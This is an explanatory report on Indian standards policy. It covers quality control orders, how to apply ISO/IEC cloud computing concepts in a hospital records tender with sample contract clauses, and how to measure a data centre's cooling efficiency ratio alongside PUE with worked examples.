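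In June DPIIT went further with the Transition Facilitation (Quality Control) Order, 2026, which lets Indian manufacturers buy from suppliers licensed under BIS's Scheme II instead of Scheme I, according to IANS's *DPIIT notifies quality control order to bolster supply chains, facilitate industry compliance* (2026). Scheme I is the older route, with factory inspections and the ISI mark. Scheme II relies mainly on laboratory tests and the manufacturer's own declaration. India Briefing's *Simplified BIS Certification in India* (2026) described Scheme II as the faster route for eligible manufacturers. The arrangement runs for five years and covers sectors including toys, protective equipment, appliances and footwear, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Launches 5-Year Transition Plan To Ease Quality Norm Compliance*.

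In *Govt Introduces Alternative Import Compliance System Instead of QCOs* (2026), Sangeetha G reported that the order aimed to cut delays and costs but that companies were worried about new scrutiny. Two months later, in *Framework To Ease and Waive QCOs for Hi-Tech Sector Soon* (2026), the same reporter wrote that the government would soon ease or waive quality control orders for the high-technology sector.

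A quality control order for any of the three documents looks unlikely in the next year or two. The government is still making some standards compulsory, with new orders on aluminium and appliances, but it would be strange for it to impose an order on cloud services while waiving orders for high-technology goods.

### The case for compulsion and the case against

DPIIT has made the clearest official case for compulsory standards. In the June statement quoted by IANS, the department said it issued quality control orders "to safeguard consumer interests", make products more reliable and help Indian industry compete. The statement was about manufactured goods, but the same reasoning applies to data centres and assisted living. An operator with an inefficient cooling system has little reason to publish its ratio, so voluntary reporting will mostly come from sites that already do well. A care recipient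 who depends on a fall detector can hardly inspect its software. If buyers cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones, careful suppliers get no reward for their extra costs.

Voluntary standards do have these weaknesses, but most of them concern missing information, which can also be supplied without certificates. Government buyers could ask every bidder for its cooling ratio and publish the answers. This would reach only firms that want government contracts, but that includes most large cloud firms. The government could also ask for the figure through its planned national data centre policy.

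The main objection to making standards compulsory is cost. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, argues that mandatory certification raises costs, hurts small and medium-sized firms and makes goods more expensive, according to Business Standard's *GTRI calls for review of quality control orders to ease trade barriers* (2026). Three days earlier, the newspaper's editorial *Unconditional reforms* (2026) complained that different ministries impose BIS certification and that the process can take up to six months. A six-month wait would be a much bigger obstacle for a cloud company that changes its service every few weeks than for a maker of aluminium pans.

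Supporters of mandatory standards can answer part of this objection. The January order gave micro enterprises six months longer than large firms, and the appliance order allowed for research imports. A cooling rule could likewise exempt small sites, which use little of the sector's electricity. The delay from certification is harder to fix, because extra time before a rule starts does not help a firm that needs a new certificate each time it changes its product.

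The other objection is that technology changes quickly. The IT ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which include voluntary measures, and the planned waivers for high-technology goods both lend this some support. Compulsory standards can also need frequent updating. The government has amended the compressor order eight times since December 2019, and compressors change slowly compared with AI. However, a rule based on the ratio of heat removed to electricity used would stay relevant longer than one that prescribed a type of machine, because the ratio does not depend on any particular cooling technology. The minimum score would still need regular revision.

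Compulsory certification would achieve very little for the cloud concepts. It could do harm for the ethics guidance, by encouraging suppliers to collect a certificate instead of examining how their device affects the person using it. It is at least workable for cooling, but the government would first need reliable figures from Indian sites to set a sensible minimum. The natural first step would be to require data centres to report their cooling figures without having to meet a pass mark.

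## Using the cloud computing concepts in a contract

A buyer can cite IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023, the cloud concepts document, to define terms such as "cloud service provider" and "private cloud" in a contract. The contract must still state how reliable the service has to be, how the supplier protects the data and where it stores them, because the document sets no rules on these.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Part 2* (2023) explains the ideas behind the terms that its companion vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22123-1, defines briefly. The two documents replaced ISO/IEC 17788, the 2014 standard that combined an overview with a vocabulary. ISO/IEC expanded the old descriptions, separated the organisations involved in a cloud service from the roles they play, and "corrected" the deployment models, which describe who uses and who controls a cloud. It also added four clauses, which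 cover data, virtualisation (running several simulated computers on one physical machine), using more than one provider, and how providers organise their services and sites.

A drafter needs both the concepts document and the vocabulary, and should give the year of each. The concepts document cites the vocabulary without a date, and under ISO/IEC's rules an undated reference means the latest edition. A new edition of the vocabulary could therefore change a contract's meaning during its term. The two texts already differ slightly, because the concepts document of September 2023 still contains "peer cloud service", a term ISO/IEC dropped from the vocabulary that February.

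### A tender for patient records

Suppose a state health department runs 20 hospitals and wants one patient records service for all of them. In its draft tender, the department asks for "a private cloud from an experienced service provider, with no sharing of resources and full interoperability".

A software company bids to provide its standard records program over the internet, on servers it would rent from a large cloud company and reserve for the hospitals. A training firm would teach the staff and transfer the old records. Almost every phrase in the tender is open to dispute, and the cloud computing concepts settle some of those disputes.

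### Is it a cloud service?

ISO/IEC lists six key characteristics that distinguish cloud computing from other ways of supplying computing.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Question for the bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Broad network access | Users reach the service over a network by standard means | Does it work on a ward tablet as well as a desktop computer? |
| Measured service | The provider meters use, so that it can monitor, control, report and bill it | What does it meter, and can the network see the figures? |
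| Multi-tenancy | Groups of users share resources but cannot reach one another's data | What separates the hospitals from the bidder's other customers? |
| On-demand self-service | The customer obtains what it needs with little or no contact with the provider | Can the network add 50 nurses without a support request? |
| Rapid elasticity and scalability | Capacity rises and falls quickly, sometimes automatically | How long does extra capacity take during an epidemic, and what is the limit? |
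| Resource pooling | The provider combines its resources to serve one or more customers | Which resources does it reserve for the network? |

ISO/IEC accepts that the analysis "is not always definitive". A flat annual fee, for instance, fits badly with ISO/IEC's comment that customers pay only for what they use, but the bidder could still meter the service. ISO/IEC recommends a verifiable statement of what each characteristic means, and the network should ask for one in the bid.

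Such a statement would also address promises of "unlimited" capacity. Under the concepts document, resources often only appear unlimited to the customer. The provider describes the limits and any delay, and the customer has to judge whether they are acceptable.

### What the network is buying

ISO/IEC recognises three capabilities types, which classify a service by what the customer can do with it:

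- **Application:** the customer uses the provider's programs. Services of this type are software as a service (SaaS).
- **Platform:** the customer runs its own programs in an environment that the provider supports. This is platform as a service (PaaS).
- **Infrastructure:** the customer obtains processing, storage or networking and installs its own software. This is infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

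Some categories combine these types. Communications as a service, which the network might use for video consultations, can offer both application and platform capabilities.

The records program is software as a service. The bidder would normally install, maintain and update it, and the network would control little beyond some user settings. If the network rented virtual machines and installed a records program itself, its staff would have to maintain the operating system and all the software they chose. A few customer scripts, such as one that compiles a monthly vaccination report, would not make the service platform as a service, because the scripts are not central to it.

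### What "private cloud" means

The short definitions of the deployment models are in the revised vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards has also adopted.

| Model | Who uses it | Who controls the resources | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | One customer only | That customer | The department runs its own servers |
| Public | Potentially any customer | The provider | The bidder's standard service |
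| Community | A group of related customers with shared requirements | At least one member of the group | Three states share servers that one of them runs |
| Hybrid | A customer that combines private and public clouds | The customer for the private part, the provider for the public part | Records on the department's servers, appointment reminders from a public service |

The bidder's offer is closer to a public cloud with reserved servers, because the bidder sells the same service to any hospital. The concepts document allows for this, since a customer can stipulate that the provider does not share its resources with others. The offer is not a private cloud because the network would not control the reserved servers, even though no other customer would use them. Suppliers often call this arrangement a "private cloud", so the tender would attract bids that do not meet its definition.

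The short definition does not explain what counts as control. A bidder might argue that the network controls the servers because it has a contractual right to give instructions. The ISO/IEC concepts document has about five pages on deployment models, which the network should check before relying on a borderline reading. The contract should also state who holds the administrator passwords, who decides when to install updates, and who can shut the servers down.

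ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Overview and vocabulary* (2014) already had the same definition of a private cloud, so suppliers cannot blame this mistake on a recent change. The definition of a hybrid cloud did change. In 2014 it covered any two different deployment models, so a department that combined its own servers with a community cloud had a hybrid cloud. The 2023 definition requires a public part, which that combination lacks. A tender that cites ITU-T Y.3500 of August 2014 uses the old definition, because the International Telecommunication Union published the 2014 text under that number.

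"No sharing of resources" also needs more detail. It might cover servers and storage but not network cables, or it might forbid the hospitals to share with each other. ISO/IEC defines a tenant as a group of users who share access to a set of resources, and one customer can have several tenants. Giving each of the twenty hospitals its own tenant would protect them from one another's mistakes. But tenants cannot reach each other's data, so a doctor could not simply open the record of a patient referred from another hospital. A single tenant with strict access rights suits this network better.

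### Who the provider is

ISO/IEC now distinguishes a party, which is a person or organisation, from a role, which is a set of activities. Customers use cloud services, providers make them available, and partners support customers or providers. One party can have several roles.

The network is the customer, and its doctors and nurses are users. The bidder is the provider of the records service. The large cloud company is also a provider, but its customer is the bidder. The training firm is a partner, as an outside auditor would be. The bidder would still be the provider if another company had written the program, because a provider makes an application available but need not have developed it.

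To qualify as "an experienced service provider" under the tender, the bidder must therefore show its own record of running such a service and cannot rely on the reputation of the company that rents it the servers.

It is less certain whether the individual hospitals are customers. The 2014 definition of a customer was a party in a "business relationship" for the purpose of using cloud services, which suggested that the customer was the department that signs the contract. The 2023 definition depends on activities, so a hospital that uses the service might also count as a customer. The contract should therefore state whether a hospital can place orders or make claims itself.

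### Two sample clauses

The first clause identifies the provider and fixes the editions:

> **Provider.** Cloud computing terms in this contract have the meanings given in ISO/IEC 22123-1:2023 and IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023. Later editions do not apply unless both parties agree in writing. The Contractor is the cloud service provider of the Patient Records Service and the Department is the cloud service customer. The Contractor is responsible to the Department for the whole service, including any part that runs on another company's cloud. Schedule 1 names each such company, and the Contractor shall give 60 days' written notice before replacing one.

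The second replaces "private cloud" and "no sharing":

> **Sharing and control.** The Contractor shall keep patient records only on servers and storage that no other customer uses. Schedule 2 lists the network equipment that the Contractor may share among customers. The 20 hospitals form one tenant. The Contractor shall give each hospital's staff access only to the records of that hospital's patients and of patients referred to it by another hospital. The Contractor controls the servers, and the parties do not treat the service as a private cloud.

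Both clauses cite the definitions without copying them, for copyright reasons. The BIS Act also prohibits documents that may give the impression that they are, or contain, an Indian Standard, so a tender annex headed "Indian Standard definitions" would be unwise.

### Where the document stops

ISO/IEC lists thirteen "cross-cutting aspects", concerns that affect every part of a cloud service. They make a good checklist, but the network has to supply the requirements.

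| Aspect | What the network must settle | Where to find more |
|---|---|---|
| Service levels, availability, performance, resiliency | How often the service may fail, and how fast it must respond and recover | ISO/IEC 19086 series |
| Security, auditability | Which protections the bidder applies, and who may check them | ISO/IEC 27017 |
| Protection of personal data | What the bidder may do with records, and when it must report a leak | ISO/IEC 27018 |
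| Interoperability, portability | Which systems must exchange data, and how the network can move elsewhere | ISO/IEC 19941 |
| Reversibility | How the network gets its records back, and when the bidder deletes its copies | The contract's exit terms |
| Governance, regulatory matters | Who takes decisions, and which laws apply | Indian law and the department's own rules |
| Maintenance and versioning | When the bidder may change the program, and with how much notice | The contract's change terms |

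The percentage behind a promise of "high availability" matters because 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, while 99.5% allows more than three and a half hours. The concepts document sets neither figure and refers readers to the ISO/IEC 19086 series on service level agreements. At the end of 2024, the Bureau of Indian Standards listed an Indian expert as the leader of amendments to that series.

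The document defines a personal data controller, who decides why and how to process the data, and a processor, who acts on the controller's instructions. Here the network would be the controller and the bidder would be the processor. These labels do not determine who is liable under Indian law. ISO/IEC 27018 covers personal data in public clouds in more detail.

There is no rule on data location either. ISO/IEC describes cloud regions and notes that customers can generally choose a broad location but seldom know the exact site. If the department wants patient records to stay in India, the contract must require it, and should also cover backups and remote access by support staff abroad.

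### Does it secure interoperability?

The concepts document has less than a page on interoperability, although commentators in the Indian trade press have presented its new cloud definitions as a way to ensure seamless exchange of data between platforms. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Interoperability and portability* (2017) covers the subject in 65 pages. India had not adopted that standard by December 2024, but a contract can still cite the international text.

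Interoperability is the ability of systems to exchange information and use what they receive. ISO/IEC divides it into five facets. If a laboratory's computer sends a blood test result to the records service, all five have to work:

- **Transport:** the two systems need a common way to send data, such as HTTPS, the protocol for secure web traffic.
- **Syntactic:** the records service must be able to read the format, such as JSON or XML.
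- **Semantic data:** both systems must give the data the same meaning. A glucose reading of 7 is slightly high in one common unit and dangerously low in another.
- **Behavioural:** the exchange must have the expected outcome. The result should appear in the right patient's record and alert the doctor.
- **Policy:** the exchange must comply with the law and with the rules of both organisations, such as limits on who may see an HIV test.

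Two suppliers could agree on every definition in the concepts document and still fail at any of these. Shared terms help the network write down what it needs, but that benefit is much smaller than the one the press described. Even the 2017 standard does not make systems compatible. ISO/IEC warned in it that declaring interoperability without a detailed analysis of what has to work together "is meaningless".

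The tender should therefore drop "full interoperability" and list the laboratory, pharmacy and billing systems that must connect. For each system, it should name the data format and a test the bidder must pass before being paid. A health data standard such as FHIR can define much of the data's format and meaning, but the network still has to choose the codes and access rules.

Portability is the ability to move data or programs elsewhere. A service can exchange data well every day and still be expensive to leave. According to ISO/IEC, customers can move almost anything if they are willing to pay, so the useful questions are about cost, risk and interruption. Printing the records and typing them into a new system does not count as data portability. The network should set the price and format of a full export in advance and ask for a trial export in the first year.

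The replacement for the 2017 text will not change this much. In July 2026 ISO/IEC's *Cloud computing* (2026) was a final draft subtitled "Overview, terminology and concepts". In March the cloud committee opened a ballot on a companion, ISO/IEC's *Cloud computing — Interoperability and portability — Part 2*, to help customers design applications that can switch providers more easily. It would help a department that builds its own software more than one that buys a finished records service.

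### Sovereign clouds and AI

The definitions date from 2023 and may not cover what suppliers now sell, including computing services for AI and products they call "sovereign clouds".

"Sovereign cloud" is not one of the deployment models, and suppliers use the term variously to promise that data stay in the country, that a local company runs the service, or that foreign courts cannot demand the data. The existing concepts help with location and control but do not settle which country's courts have power over a provider. If a bidder offers the hospitals a sovereign cloud, the department should ask which of these promises it is making.

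A separate technical specification from the cloud committee, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing and distributed platforms* (final draft, 2024), helps organisations decide how much autonomy they want and which technical choices would provide it. Of its five worked examples, the one on making critical data recoverable is closest to a hospital's needs. On 27 March 2026 ISO/IEC registered a project to turn the specification into a full International Standard. India may also write its own document, since the draft terms of reference for the BIS cloud panel cover gaps in data sovereignty.

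AI services fit the old categories better. Renting processors to train a model is an infrastructure service, an environment for building models is a platform, and a tool that summarises patient notes is an application. ISO/IEC defines the "applications" that a customer may deploy on a platform broadly enough to include AI training data. The committee still saw a need for more, and on 31 March 2026 it opened a ballot on ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Cloud computing — Cloud computing support for AI services*, which would cover the life cycle of AI systems.

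The classification does not cover the hospitals' most important question, whether the bidder may train a model on their records. The 2014 vocabulary has a class of "derived data", which the provider controls and which results from the customer's use of the service, such as usage logs. A bidder might try to put a trained model in that class, so the contract should prohibit such training or state the conditions for it.

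India replaced its cloud vocabulary in 2026 with a text that ISO and IEC had published in February 2023, and ISO/IEC's list of the main changes does not mention sovereignty or AI. These facts do not support the claim by some commentators that sovereign AI models forced an update of the cloud definitions within months. In April 2026, under a request from the European Commission, European standards bodies approved without modification the concepts text that the Bureau of Indian Standards had adopted in February. That suggests the basic terms are still useful, even if they need additions.

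### What a supplier can claim

A supplier should not claim that its service "conforms to" or "is certified to" IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023. The BIS Act bans public claims of conformity without a certificate, and the standard contains little that could be certified. This is because the Act defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements "are fulfilled", and the standard consists almost entirely of descriptions. For example, a service that fails every week can still fit its definition of software as a service.

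A supplier can describe its offer in the document's terms. The records company could write in its bid: "We use cloud terms as ISO/IEC 22123-1:2023 and 22123-2:2023 define them. We offer software as a service on a public cloud, with servers reserved for the Department. We are the provider and we control the servers." The department can check these statements against the company's contracts and system records. Claims about security or reliability need separate evidence, such as an audit report or a year of outage figures.

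## Measuring a data centre's cooling efficiency ratio

The cooling efficiency ratio (CER) is the heat that a cooling system removes from a data centre in a year, divided by the electricity the system uses. A higher ratio is better. At a ratio of 4, one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity removes four kilowatt-hours of heat. This is possible because a cooling system moves heat outdoors, as a refrigerator moves heat into the kitchen, and moving heat takes less energy than producing it.

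The Indian Standard's original is a 16-page document that ISO/IEC (2023) sells for 100 Swiss francs. ISO/IEC writes in the introduction that the document "does not specify limits or targets", so sites with ratios of 2 and 6 can both follow it fully. A buyer who wants a minimum ratio has to put it in the contract.

The ratio applies only to cooling that runs on electricity. ISO/IEC excludes absorption chillers, which use heat, such as waste steam, instead of an electric compressor. Their pumps use a little electricity, and dividing the heat they remove by that electricity would give a very high ratio that left out their main source of energy. A site with both kinds of chiller could meter the electric ones separately and state that its figure covers only those.

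ISO/IEC recommends reporting power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total energy use divided by computing energy, alongside the cooling ratio. Both cover 12 months. At a PUE of 1.5, the site uses half a kilowatt-hour on cooling, power losses, lighting and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. India had adopted the 2016 edition of the PUE standard, which ISO/IEC (2026) replaced in January 2026. The cooling document cites the PUE standard without a year, so an operator should state which edition it used.

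### Drawing the boundary and listing the equipment

The operator first decides which rooms and machines belong to the data centre. All the cooling electricity counts in a dedicated building, but in an office block or hospital the operator counts only the part used to remove the data centre's heat. The operator should use the same boundary for PUE so that both figures cover the same rooms and machines. For PUE, ISO/IEC does not let a colocation site, which rents space to several customers, leave out shared corridors and meeting rooms.

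The operator next lists everything that uses electricity for cooling. In a typical large site this means the chillers that make cold water, the pumps and valves, the fans on the cooling towers and the fans that blow air through the server rooms. ISO/IEC requires the operator to measure all of this electricity use. If a site reuses its heat, for example to warm nearby offices, the only exception is the extra equipment that distributes the reused heat around the building.

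### Finding the heat

An operator can measure the heat directly or infer it from electricity use.

Direct measurement means metering the coolant, usually water. The heat removed is the water's volume times its temperature rise times its heat capacity. In an example from ISO/IEC's PUE standard, 50,000 cubic metres of water arrive at 15°C and leave at 25°C. Each cubic metre carries 1.163 kWh per degree, so the water removes 581,500 kWh. A heat meter calculates this automatically. If the site has spare pipes, each needs its own meter. Where outside air cools the servers directly, the operator has to measure everything that affects the air's heat capacity, including humidity, which in a coastal Indian city changes greatly between winter and the monsoon.

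The other method needs no heat meter, because almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. The operator adds up the energy used by the computers, the losses in transformers, cables and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS, the battery systems that cover power cuts), and the energy used by the lighting.

The standard supports both methods, though not very clearly. ISO/IEC infers the heat from electricity when defining the ratio, but its measurement clause requires the operator to measure the coolant's volume and heat capacity. An earlier European standard, EN 50600-4-7, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2020) published, defines the numerator as the heat removed. A cautious operator would meter the coolant for the reported figure and use the electricity as a check.

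Calculating the heat from the water's temperature rise is sensitive to thermometer error. If the water warms by only five degrees and the two thermometers have a combined error of half a degree, the calculated heat is off by 10%, and a true ratio of 4.0 could come out as 3.6 or 4.4. Inferring the heat from electricity use is inaccurate when heat enters or leaves by another route. Sunlight on the roof adds heat that no electricity meter records, and a transformer in the yard releases heat into the open air, where the cooling system doesn't have to remove it.

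### Metering for a year and calculating

The operator records heat and electricity over the same 12 months. ISO/IEC does not say how often to take readings, but monthly readings let the operator calculate a new 12-month ratio every month. The meters must record energy in kilowatt-hours, because a reading in kilowatts shows power at only one moment. The electricity meters that ISO/IEC requires for PUE would also suit the cooling ratio. These must be accuracy class 2 or better, which means an error of roughly 2% at most in normal use, and ISO/IEC recommends class 1.

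The operator divides the year's total heat by its total cooling electricity. Averaging the twelve monthly ratios instead is a mistake because, if the heat is steady all year, the average gives the efficient winter months too much weight and the result is too high.

### What to report

ISO/IEC sets out what information an operator must provide with a reported ratio, what it must keep available on request, and what is useful but not required.

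| Occasion | Details |
|---|---|
| Any reported ratio | The data centre, the ratio, and the last day of the measurement period |
| Public report | Also a contact, the location, and whether the cooling system is dedicated or shared |
| On request | Start and completion dates, computing energy, room sizes, outdoor temperature and humidity (minimum, maximum and average), altitude, and PUE with its category |
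| Recommended | Among others: design load, auditor and audit method, number of servers, age of the equipment, and details of the cooling |

The ratio normally has one decimal place. ISO/IEC gives the example "CER (2018-12-31) = 3,5", which means the data centre had a ratio of 3.5 for 2018.

The PUE category shows where the operator measured the computing energy. In category 1 the meter is at the output of the UPS, in category 2 it is at the distribution equipment nearer the servers, and in category 3 it is at the servers. A category 1 meter counts losses in the cables between it and the servers as computing energy, which makes the PUE look slightly better. The cooling ratio does not change, because those losses become heat however they are counted.

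### A worked example

Take a data centre in its own building, with computers that draw an average of one megawatt all year.

| Use of electricity | MWh in the year |
|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 8,760 |
| Power losses | 700 |
| Lighting | 100 |
| Cooling | 2,390 |
| Total | 11,950 |

The heat removed is 8,760 + 700 + 100 = 9,560 MWh. Dividing this by the 2,390 MWh used for cooling gives a cooling efficiency ratio of 4.0. PUE is the total energy use of 11,950 MWh divided by the 8,760 MWh used by IT equipment, or 1.36.

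If the water warmed by ten degrees, an operator checking this with a heat meter would expect a flow of about 822,000 cubic metres over the year, or around 94 cubic metres an hour, counting the same water each time it circulates. A large difference from that figure would mean a faulty meter, a pipe left out of the measurement or heat leaving some other way.

If the year was 2025, the operator could report: "Site A, dedicated cooling system: CER (2025-12-31) = 4.0, PUE category 2 (2025-12-31) = 1.36."

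### The link between the two measures

Both figures are calculated from the same electricity use, so one formula connects them. Let L be the energy used by power losses and lighting as a share of computing energy, which in the example is 800 ÷ 8,760, or 0.091.

For each unit of computing energy, the site produces 1 + L units of heat. Removing that heat takes (1 + L) ÷ CER units of electricity. Total energy per unit of computing is the sum of the two:

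PUE = (1 + L) × (1 + 1 ÷ CER)

In the example this is 1.091 × 1.25, which again gives 1.36. Turned round, the formula gives the cooling ratio from PUE:

CER = (1 + L) ÷ (PUE − 1 − L)

The link between the two figures holds only if all the electricity for computing, losses and lighting becomes heat that the cooling system removes, and sunlight and people add no significant heat. Both figures must cover the same boundary and months. All the cooling must run on electricity included in the site's total, and each fan and pump must count only once, either as part of the cooling system or as part of the load it cools.

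Operators with several server rooms can use the link between the cooling efficiency ratio and PUE to estimate a PUE for each room, which is one of the uses ISO/IEC describes. Suppose one room's computers use 3,000 MWh and its losses are 300 MWh. If the site-wide ratio is 4.0, cooling the room takes 825 MWh and the room's PUE is 1.38. This assumes that every room is equally easy to cool, so the estimate will be too low for a room with badly arranged racks.

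The cooling ratio also responds more strongly than PUE to changes in the cooling system. If the example site cut its cooling electricity by 10%, the ratio would rise from 4.0 to 4.4, while PUE would fall only from 1.36 to 1.34. An engineer testing a new pump will therefore see any improvement sooner in the ratio.

### Where fans and pumps count

The fans in a server room are part of the cooling system, but their motors also heat the air they move. In the ISO/IEC standard, a note to the definition of "energy loss" lists room fans and pumps as examples of losses. The measurement clause requires the operator to count the electricity used by all components of the cooling infrastructure as cooling electricity.

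Suppose room fans account for 390 of the example site's 2,390 MWh of cooling. The ratio then depends on how the operator treats them:

| Treatment of the fans | Heat (MWh) | Cooling electricity (MWh) | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, with heat inferred from the other electricity | 9,560 | 2,390 | 4.0 |
| Cooling, with heat measured in the water | 9,950 | 2,390 | 4.2 |
| Losses | 9,950 | 2,000 | 5.0 |

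PUE is 1.36 in all three cases because total energy use does not change, but two honest operators could report cooling efficiency ratios of 4.0 and 5.0 for the same building. Counting the fans as cooling seems the better reading, since the measurement clause is a requirement and the other passage only gives examples. The worked example counts them this way and leaves their heat out of the 9,560 MWh. When heat is measured in the water, the formula linking the ratio to PUE is no longer exact and gives 1.35 instead of 1.36.

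Liquid cooling creates a similar problem. In direct-to-chip cooling, pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the processors. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC standard for PUE, fans and pumps inside a rack count as computing equipment, but the same pump in a cabinet elsewhere in the room would count as cooling. If pumps used 100 MWh of the example site's cooling electricity, moving them into the racks would raise the cooling ratio to 4.2 and lower PUE to 1.35 without saving any energy. A report on a liquid-cooled site should state where the pumps are.

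### A steady ratio can hide growing waste

Suppose the example site's power equipment starts wasting another 500 MWh a year, while the cooling system works as well as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (MWh) | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Losses and lighting (MWh) | 800 | 1,300 |
| Heat (MWh) | 9,560 | 10,060 |
| Cooling (MWh) | 2,390 | 2,515 |
| CER | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| PUE | 1.36 | 1.44 |

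The site uses 625 MWh more, 500 in the power equipment and 125 to remove the extra heat. The cooling ratio does not change, because the wasted electricity counts as heat to remove like any other. The ratio could even improve if the chillers ran more efficiently at a higher load. This is a good reason to insist on seeing PUE as well.

### How measurements go wrong

The easiest mistake is to measure the cooling efficiency ratio (CER) only in winter. From December to February, the example site might remove 2,357 MWh of heat with 430 MWh of electricity, a ratio of 5.5. For the other nine months, the ratio would be 3.7. The required format gives only the end date, so "CER (2025-02-28) = 5.5" looks like a full-year figure. A buyer should ask for the start date and the outdoor temperatures.

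ISO/IEC calls a ratio for a shorter period an interim cooling efficiency ratio. An engineer can use it to check a repair by plotting it against the outdoor temperature before and after the work. If the repair worked, the ratio will be higher at the same temperature.

Measurements over short periods can give very high ratios. *Field performance of dew point cooling for edge data centre* describes a cooler at a small British site that works by evaporating water. It removed up to 40 units of heat per unit of electricity in selected operating periods. If the example site could sustain that ratio all year, it would need 239 MWh for cooling instead of 2,390 MWh. However, a peak ratio measured in a cool country does not show what annual ratio to expect in Chennai.

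Leaving cooling equipment out of the measurement also raises the ratio. Suppose the chillers use 1,500 of the 2,390 MWh and the pumps and fans use the rest. An operator who meters only the chillers will report a ratio of 6.4. Checking the site's total against its electricity bill reveals the error. Computing, losses, lighting and chillers add up to 11,060 MWh, but the bill is for 11,950 MWh because it includes the 890 MWh used by the pumps and fans.

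Shared chillers cause the largest errors. In a hypothetical case, the example data centre shares a building with offices, and one cooling system uses 3,200 MWh to remove 12,800 MWh of heat, of which 9,560 MWh comes from the data centre.

| Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Data centre's heat ÷ all the cooling electricity | 3.0 |
| All the heat ÷ data centre's share of the electricity | 5.4 |
| Data centre's heat ÷ a share based on floor area (20%) | 14.9 |
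| Data centre's heat ÷ a share based on heat (75%) | 4.0 |

When a data centre shares its cooling system with offices, the only reasonable way to divide the cooling electricity is by the heat removed from each part of the building, which requires heat meters on the pipes to each part. Monthly division is better than yearly because offices need most of their cooling in hot weather, when chillers are least efficient. If the offices also use UPS-protected sockets, the operator has to divide the UPS losses too, as SIST points out. For sites that can't separate their shared systems, ISO/IEC rules out an ordinary PUE and offers a version for mixed-use buildings.

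The cooling document does not say how to count bought-in chilled water. If the example site bought its cold water from a district cooling company and used only 478 MWh for its own pumps and fans, counting that electricity alone would give a ratio of 20. The PUE standard sensibly adds the supplier's electricity, calculated by multiplying the heat by the electricity the supplier uses per unit of cooling. With a factor of 0.2, the figure in ISO/IEC's example, the ratio returns to 4.0. If the factor is unknown, the operator must use 0.4 for PUE, and the same factor would give a cooling ratio of 2.2. An operator who applies this rule to the cooling ratio should say so.

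People can misread a correct cooling ratio from a part-empty hall as a sign of poor equipment. If the example site is new and runs at a quarter of its planned load, with computing using 2,190 MWh, losses and lighting 500 MWh and cooling 1,076 MWh, its cooling ratio is 2.5 and its PUE is 1.72. The equipment may be good, but fans, pumps and power supplies usually use more than a quarter of their full-load electricity when they do a quarter of the work. Comparing the computing energy with the design load will show that the low load is the cause.

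The last mistake is to present a design figure as a measurement. In February 2026 Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that DC Tuas, a new 58-megawatt data centre in Singapore with direct-to-chip cooling, "achieves" a PUE of 1.25. The site had only just opened, so nobody could yet have measured its PUE over 12 months. Customers had committed to more than 90% of the space, but their servers were not necessarily running. ISO/IEC calls a projected figure "designed PUE", and a PUE reported without an end date for the measurement period is usually of this kind.

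Ratings for single machines cause the same confusion. A chiller's coefficient of performance comes from a test under controlled conditions, and ISO/IEC describes it as a maximum, not a realistic value for a working data centre.

### Published figures from hot climates

Operators usually publish PUE but seldom the cooling ratio. Amazon Web Services (AWS) reports annual average PUE for its own data centres, and its *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Mumbai and Hyderabad. For comparison, AWS (2026) gives figures for Jakarta, which is hot and humid all year, and AWS's *Malaysia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives an Asia-Pacific average. The last column below, calculated from the link formula rather than reported by AWS, shows the cooling ratio that each 2025 figure would imply if losses and lighting equalled 5% to 10% of computing energy.

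| AWS location | PUE 2023 | PUE 2024 | PUE 2025 | Implied CER 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 3.0 to 3.7 |
| Hyderabad | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.8 to 3.3 |
| Jakarta | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 4.4 to 5.8 |
| Asia-Pacific average | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 5.3 to 7.3 |

PUE at both Indian locations improved every year but remained well above the regional average. Climate can't fully explain this, since Jakarta is at least as hot and did better. Jakarta's PUE also got worse in 2024 and then improved sharply, which could be due to new halls filling up, different equipment or the weather. PUE alone can't identify the cause, and ISO/IEC forbids using it to compare different data centres for much the same reason. A measured cooling ratio would at least show whether the cooling was responsible.

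Most recent figures for liquid cooling in hot places come from simulations. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated a year at a data centre in hot, humid Tampa, Florida. With air cooling, PUE was close to 1.4 over the year but peaked at 1.68. Direct-to-chip cooling with warm water cut the peak to 1.48. Warm water helps because it can often release its heat to the outside air without a chiller.

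*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) models PUE for 589 combinations of climate zone and water temperature, spanning 19 zones and 20°C to 50°C. PUE ranged from 1.07 to 1.18 with evaporative cooling and from 1.07 to 1.19 with dry cooling, which uses no evaporation. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three-quarters of the combinations. These figures are much better than those AWS reports for India, but they come from a model. Some published figures are only goals. *Taming the Terawatt Tsunami*, a National University of Singapore presentation by Lee, lists a PUE below 1.06 under "target outcomes" for immersion cooling, which submerges servers in liquid.

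At such low values, PUE is a poor guide to the cooling ratio. The median PUE for dry cooling in the 19-zone study was 1.075. The cooling ratio would be about 19 if losses and lighting were 2% of computing energy, and 42 if they were 5%. Operators of liquid-cooled sites therefore have to measure the ratio, because they can't estimate it from PUE. ISO/IEC recommends measuring any PUE of 1.15 or lower with a meter closer to the servers than the UPS is.

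### Grades for chilled-water plants

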